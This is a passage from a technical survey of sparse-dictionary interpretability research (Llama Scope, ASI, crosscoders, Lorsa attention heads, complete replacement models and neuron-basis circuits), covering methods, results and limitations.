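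Wang and colleagues propose that low rank leads to dead features because training starts from random directions, most of which lie outside the space that attention outputs occupy. Such a feature scores low on every real input, so TopK doesn't select it and it gets no signal to improve. They say they have shown only a strong correlation and have not resolved the causal mechanism. Low rank also can't be the only cause. In their tests with 32,768 features and L0 set to 32, 80% of the features for the middle layer's attention output were dead, but so were 46% of those for the same layer's residual stream, which has a high effective rank.

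Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), changes only the starting point. It takes the top 768 of the 4,096 directions, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and projects every initial decoder direction onto the space they span:

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}} \leftarrow V V^{\top} W_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}$$

Every feature therefore begins in a region where activations vary. The usual remedy for dead features is an auxiliary loss, which trains them to reconstruct what the live features leave out. The table gives the number of dead features out of 32,768 in Llama-3.1-8B's attention dictionaries, with the normalized reconstruction error in brackets.

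| Layer | Plain TopK | With auxiliary loss | With ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25,836 (0.329) | 98 (0.298) | 5,308 (0.289) |
| 15 | 16,144 (0.334) | 55 (0.322) | 4 (0.317) |
| 23 | 15,542 (0.213) | 332 (0.202) | 27 (0.201) |

ASI has the lowest error in every row, even in layer 7, where it leaves far more dead features than the auxiliary loss does. Reviving a feature evidently doesn't guarantee that it helps reduce the error. ASI also didn't make the surviving features easier to interpret. In a blind review of 50 features from each dictionary, 31 of the ASI features and 30 of the plain ones showed a clear pattern, and 8 of each showed none.

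With a million features, plain TopK left 87% of them dead. Wang and colleagues cut this to under 1%, but only by combining ASI with the SparseAdam optimizer. The standard optimizer, Adam, bases each update partly on a running record of past ones. If a feature has been inactive for a while, its record is out of date, and it can get a badly sized update when it next activates. SparseAdam updates a feature and its record only when the feature is active.

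ASI also fails when K starts high and falls during training, which is how the group trained Llama Scope. In a related test with JumpReLU autoencoders, the directions drifted out of the active space while many features were on. Retraining the Llama Scope attention dictionaries with ASI would therefore require dropping the original K schedule.

### What the group built next

In February 2025 the group released Llama Scope R1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write out its reasoning. The release is much smaller than the original suite. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists dictionaries of 32K features on the residual stream. According to the site, the group trained one version on 400 million tokens of SlimPajama and 400 million of OpenR1-Math, a set of worked mathematics problems, and another on 800 million tokens of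 OpenR1-Math alone. One feature in the math-only version is automatically labeled as responding to numbers in geometric calculations.

The group expanded its software library, Language-Model-SAEs, alongside these releases and has since renamed it *Llamascopium*. The library splits training across many processors, supports most current kinds of sparse dictionary, and includes a web interface for inspecting features. It can convert dictionaries to and from the format of SAELens, another widely used library, and its documentation shows how to load Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's later suite for the Gemma 3 models.

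A Llama Scope dictionary describes a finished model. To find out when features appear during training, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders, which read activations from several models at once. They took 32 saved snapshots $\theta$ of Pythia, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. All the snapshots share one set of feature activations, but each has its own encoder and decoder:

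$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}$$

Here $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activation of snapshot $\theta$ on token $x$, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the features sparse. The training penalty grows with the length of a feature's decoder direction in each snapshot. If a feature is absent from a snapshot, a long direction there adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it toward zero. The lengths across snapshots therefore show when a feature appears and how strong it becomes.

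Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Others were present in the random network and slowly faded during training, so finding a feature with a dictionary does not by itself show that the model learned it during training. Features that detect the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. That order makes sense because an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest, at 0.31 across 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity.

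The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that the model spends this period learning how common each token is and which tokens follow which. The sparse features form only after the loss comes close to the lowest value that such statistics allow. The researchers call the two periods a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

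They also connected features to behavior. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed earlier in training than features that mark the end of the inserted phrase. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only those features restored it. They acknowledged that the tasks were simple and that all the models were from the Pythia family. They believed they were the first to study training with crosscoders, but *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), from another group, had come out slightly earlier the same month. It compared two or three snapshots at a time and likewise found that features for specific tokens gave way to more abstract grammatical ones.

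### Are the features useful?

Sparse autoencoders have often performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team moved most of its effort to other work but kept autoencoders as one tool among several.

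Other tests in 2025 had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, used 113 classification datasets under conditions that should favor sparse features, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering, or changing a model's behavior by adding a feature's direction to its activations, and found that asking for the behavior in the prompt worked better.

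Some of the steering result may come from a poor choice of features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that many features respond to a concept in the input without affecting the output, and that steering improves two- to threefold when researchers exclude them. Alibaba's Qwen team makes the most ambitious case for practical use in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for seven Qwen models. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. This is a single case, and the team did not compare suppressing the feature with instructing the model to answer in English. The team also uses features to classify toxic text and to reduce language mixing during training. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries cover every layer but only the residual stream, so they are less suited to circuit tracing than Llama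 Scope's.

Another reply is that these tests measure the wrong thing. A dictionary can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a linear probe needs labeled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. For example, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied a Qwen model in which each layer has 128 subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. They used a dictionary of about a million features per layer to work out which features each expert drives. For one expert, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 2% for the other experts. Another expert handled both fitness and algorithms, but the algorithms theme barely showed up in a count of the tokens sent to it. Zhuo and colleagues warn that the dictionary can split one feature into several or absorb one into another.

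The negative results also tested classification, whereas OpenMOSS wants dictionaries for circuit tracing. A probe can detect harmful intent in a prompt, but it can't trace which earlier features led the model to represent that intent. A dictionary that classifies less accurately than a probe may still capture those intermediate steps correctly. But both uses depend on how much of the model's activity the dictionary captures, and Llama Scope's reconstructions leave out enough to make the model's predictions measurably worse.

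## Attention taken apart, 2025 to 2026: Lorsa and complete replacement models

A researcher with a Llama Scope dictionary still has to examine the model's own attention heads to explain why information moved from one token to another, and nobody has interpreted most of those heads. In April 2025, He and colleagues proposed Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which imitates each attention layer with thousands of narrower heads.

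The method starts from the hypothesis of attention superposition, which is that a model spreads one attention unit over several heads and that one head holds parts of several units. An attention unit is one interpretable operation that moves information between tokens, such as copying the surname that followed a first name earlier in the text. If this hypothesis is right, a single head's attention pattern explains only part of a unit, and could mislead a researcher because the head also holds parts of other units.

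Some of the evidence predates Lorsa. Successor heads perform several unrelated functions, and in Othello-GPT two heads jointly activated one feature. Zhengfu He and colleagues also cite an artificial case that Anthropic researchers constructed, in which two heads contain five known units.

The researchers made their own estimate of how many attention units span several heads, using Lorsa heads trained on Pythia-160M, which has 12 attention heads per layer. For each Lorsa head, they counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of its output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. By this count, about half of the units span several heads. The paper's main text puts the share at about 25%, which is the share that span three or more. Both figures assume that Lorsa heads correspond to real units in the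 model, and dividing up the same layer another way could give a different share.

### How a Lorsa layer works

An ordinary head in Llama-3.1-8B reads and writes in 128 dimensions, which leaves room for many features to mix. A Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction, so the vectors $w_v$ and $w_o$ take the place of the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$:

$$v_j = w_v^{\top} x_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

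The head measures how strongly each token contains the direction $w_v$, averages these values $v_j$ using the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and writes $w_o$ with the resulting strength $z_i$. Suppose a head reads a direction for "Potter", and $v$ is 5 on that token and 0 on all others. If the attention weight from the current token to "Potter" is 0.7, then $z$ is 3.5. This number is the head's activation, which researchers can study as they would a feature's. The terms $A_{ij} v_j$, which the group calls the z pattern, show how much each token contributed.

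Ideally the QK circuit would also have one dimension, but Lorsa's performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. He and colleagues suggest that some units may need several dimensions to determine where to attend. An induction head, for instance, has to match many different tokens, each with its own feature. They therefore kept the original number of query and key dimensions and saved parameters by having groups of heads share query and key weights. Heads in a group attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they read and write.

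For each token, the TopK rule keeps the heads with the largest activations and drops the rest. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum of the remaining outputs matches the output of the real attention layer:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{h \in \mathrm{TopK}(z_i)} z_i^h\, w_o^h, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat y_i - \mathrm{Attn}(x)_i \rVert_2^2$$

Like a transcoder, Lorsa predicts a layer's output from its input. The group trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, using 800 million tokens for each model.

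| One layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Original attention | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Heads active per token | 32 | 128 |
| Independent QK circuits | 32 | 256 |
| Dimensions each head reads and writes | 128 | 1 |
| Parameters | 64 million | 512 million |

In the Llama version, 128 Lorsa heads share each QK circuit. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to one ordinary head whose 128 dimensions can switch on and off separately. Lorsa might therefore do little more than split the original heads' output into sparse pieces. To check, they trained a version whose query and key weights were fixed copies of the originals. It left 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% for a version that learned these weights from a random start. The learned weights capture something the copies miss, but the difference is small,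 so the original attention patterns are enough for most of what Lorsa reproduces.

### What the heads do

To compare Lorsa heads with sparse autoencoder features, the group had GPT-4o write an explanation of each one from the passages where it was most active. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict activations on four strongly activating passages and four random ones. A similar test covered z patterns. Across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M and both tests, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The two methods were roughly even overall. At the 5% threshold the group used, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24 comparisons. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers. The group did not run these tests on Llama, where the evidence that heads are readable consists of examples.

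He and colleagues also searched Pythia-160M for behaviors already known in ordinary heads. They found Lorsa versions of induction heads, name movers, successor heads and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared. They also found attention sinks, which attend to the start of the text. The Lorsa versions are often more specific than the originals, with separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. One induction head predicts only "you", when a word such as "thank" that came before "you" earlier in the text appears again. Two of the original induction heads contribute almost equally to its output. Studying either one alone would show only half of this Lorsa head, mixed with other kinds of induction.

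The version of He and colleagues' paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 adds subtoken induction heads, which work on characters instead of whole tokens. Ordinary induction fails if the same word is split into tokens differently the second time. Suppose "Marion" first appears as a single token, and the name later begins with the token "M". Ordinary induction has no earlier "M" token to match, but a head that works on characters could still predict "arion".

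In Llama-3.1-8B the group found a family of heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads do the same for the second number, responding to numbers from 38 to 63, numbers from 55 to 99, and numbers that end in 2, which leaves only 62.

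To measure these ranges, He and colleagues recorded each head's activation on a 100 by 100 grid of additions. Identifying the six heads shows how the model fetches the two numbers, but not how it adds them. The ranges also depend on the operation, so a short label based on one kind of problem would be incomplete. For example, one head responds in addition when the second number ends in 2, in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in division when the second number is exactly 2.

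Another set of Llama heads attends to words about one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in a sentence. He and colleagues hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available and so favor related vocabulary.

The Lorsa paper lists the shared QK circuits as a significant limitation, because it isn't clear that heads which share one can be understood independently. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, as were most autoencoder features for the same attention outputs. The two methods tend to make large errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so both may be missing the same kind of information. Lorsa's errors are larger, as expected, because predicting a layer's output from its input is harder than rebuilding the output from itself. Since each Lorsa layer imitates a single attention layer, the method can't identify a unit that the model spreads across several layers.

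Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work in sequence, as previous-token and induction heads do, also failed. The group traced an induction circuit in a two-layer toy model after replacing its attention layers with Lorsa and its MLP layers with transcoders, but found nothing more interesting in a model that small.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing and the missing half

Anthropic had meanwhile developed circuit tracing around the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, replaces these layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, in which each node is an active feature and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another. On a prompt that asks for the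 capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph can show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then help produce "Austin".

The method keeps the model's own attention layers and holds their attention patterns fixed, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. This makes the connections linear but leaves out why a head attended to a particular token, which is the central step in induction. In the "Harry Potter" example, the graph can show information moving from "Potter" to the second "Harry", but not that the head found "Potter" by matching the two occurrences of "Harry".

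Anthropic's team tried an idea close to Lorsa, the "Attention Replacement Layer", which it described in an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread. This layer has many heads and is trained to imitate an ordinary attention layer, with a penalty that favors low-rank QK and OV circuits. The team hoped it would answer most of their questions about attention at once, then turned to narrower studies. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added the results to attribution graphs. A year and a half earlier, OpenMOSS had split attention scores into pairs of features in its Othello-GPT work.

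### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS combined its two methods in *Bridging the Attention Gap*, which it announced on 12 February 2026. A complete replacement model uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers and Lorsa in place of the attention layers, so every node inside the graph is either a transcoder feature or a Lorsa head. With the attention weights fixed, the connections follow from the definition of a Lorsa head. If feature $k$ has direction $d_k$ and activation $f_{k,j}$ on token $j$, its contribution to a Lorsa head on token $i$ is

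$$A_{ij}\, f_{k,j}\; w_v^{\top} d_k$$

The Lorsa head then contributes to later features through its single output direction $w_o$. A connection between features on different tokens here passes through a Lorsa head with its own activation and label, whereas in Anthropic's original graphs it can pass through many ordinary heads.

A separate step, QK tracing, explains the attention weights $A_{ij}$, again by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose the current token has features $a$ and $b$, and an earlier token has $c$ and $d$. If the pairs $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ contribute 3, 0, 1 and −1, the score is 3. The largest pairwise contribution comes from $ac$. The pairs that include $c$ add up to 4. This sum is the marginal contribution of $c$, which measures how much $c$ attracts attention overall. Neuronpedia's interface lists the top contributors of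 both kinds for each Lorsa head, according to its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

Llama Scope 2, OpenMOSS's release for Qwen3-1.7B, keeps the Llama name although Qwen is an Alibaba model. It includes Lorsa layers of about 16,000 heads each, with 64 active per token. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced on 21 April 2026, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that Neuronpedia users could generate these graphs for their own prompts. One of their examples is a graph of the Dallas prompt, which now shows Lorsa heads as triangles among the transcoder features, drawn as circles.

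The problem of shared QK circuits remains. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide to training these layers, strongly recommends starting from the original model's attention weights. Its example for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B has 65,536 Lorsa heads but only 16 QK circuits, as many as the original layer has heads. Each circuit is shared by 4,096 Lorsa heads, compared with 128 in the Llama version. Heads that share a circuit have the same attention score for any two tokens, so QK tracing gives them all the same explanation. If the original model has combined several units in one QK circuit, a Lorsa layer built this way may not separate them.

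Researchers have also combined Lorsa and transcoders outside language. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies them to Leela Chess Zero.

Replacing the attention layers as well as the MLP layers adds another source of error, but there are ways to explain attention without replacing its layers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which identifies the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend from one token to another. It needs only one run of the original model and no patching. Its units are still the original heads, however, so it doesn't divide a head into separate units as Lorsa is meant to.

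### Are learned features necessary?

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found circuits of ordinary MLP neurons that were as small and as accurate as circuits of autoencoder features from Llama Scope.

Their main test used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", where the model must choose a verb that agrees with the subject. They kept the activations in a candidate circuit, set the rest to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller,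 and a better method of scoring each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap.

Besides the simple task of choosing the right verb, Arora and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's example with cities, states and capitals. In the instruct version of the model, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. Neurons also have the practical advantage of needing no extra training and leaving no reconstruction error, whereas the Llama Scope circuits could include error terms.

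The best evidence for learned features comes from a paper by Shabalin and Piotrowski that is mostly critical of them. They had to train a correction before neurons preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were harder. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the chosen neuron in almost none. A small circuit of neurons can therefore predict the model's behavior well even when a person can't be sure what each neuron means.

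These results apply mainly to the transcoder half of a complete replacement model. Arora and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed when they scored neurons, so their circuits don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. A researcher could accept their argument and use neurons for the MLP layers, but still use Lorsa for attention.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

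The change reflects a judgment about which research will be useful soon, since Anthropic needs to monitor models already in use. It doesn't show that attribution graphs are wrong. But the team that developed them has concluded that a full explanation is too distant a goal to organize its work around, and OpenMOSS's plan to break every layer of a model into sparse parts depends on that goal being within reach. The two approaches also answer different questions. A translation tool might show that a model is representing Texas, but a researcher would still need a way to trace how "Dallas" led to that representation.
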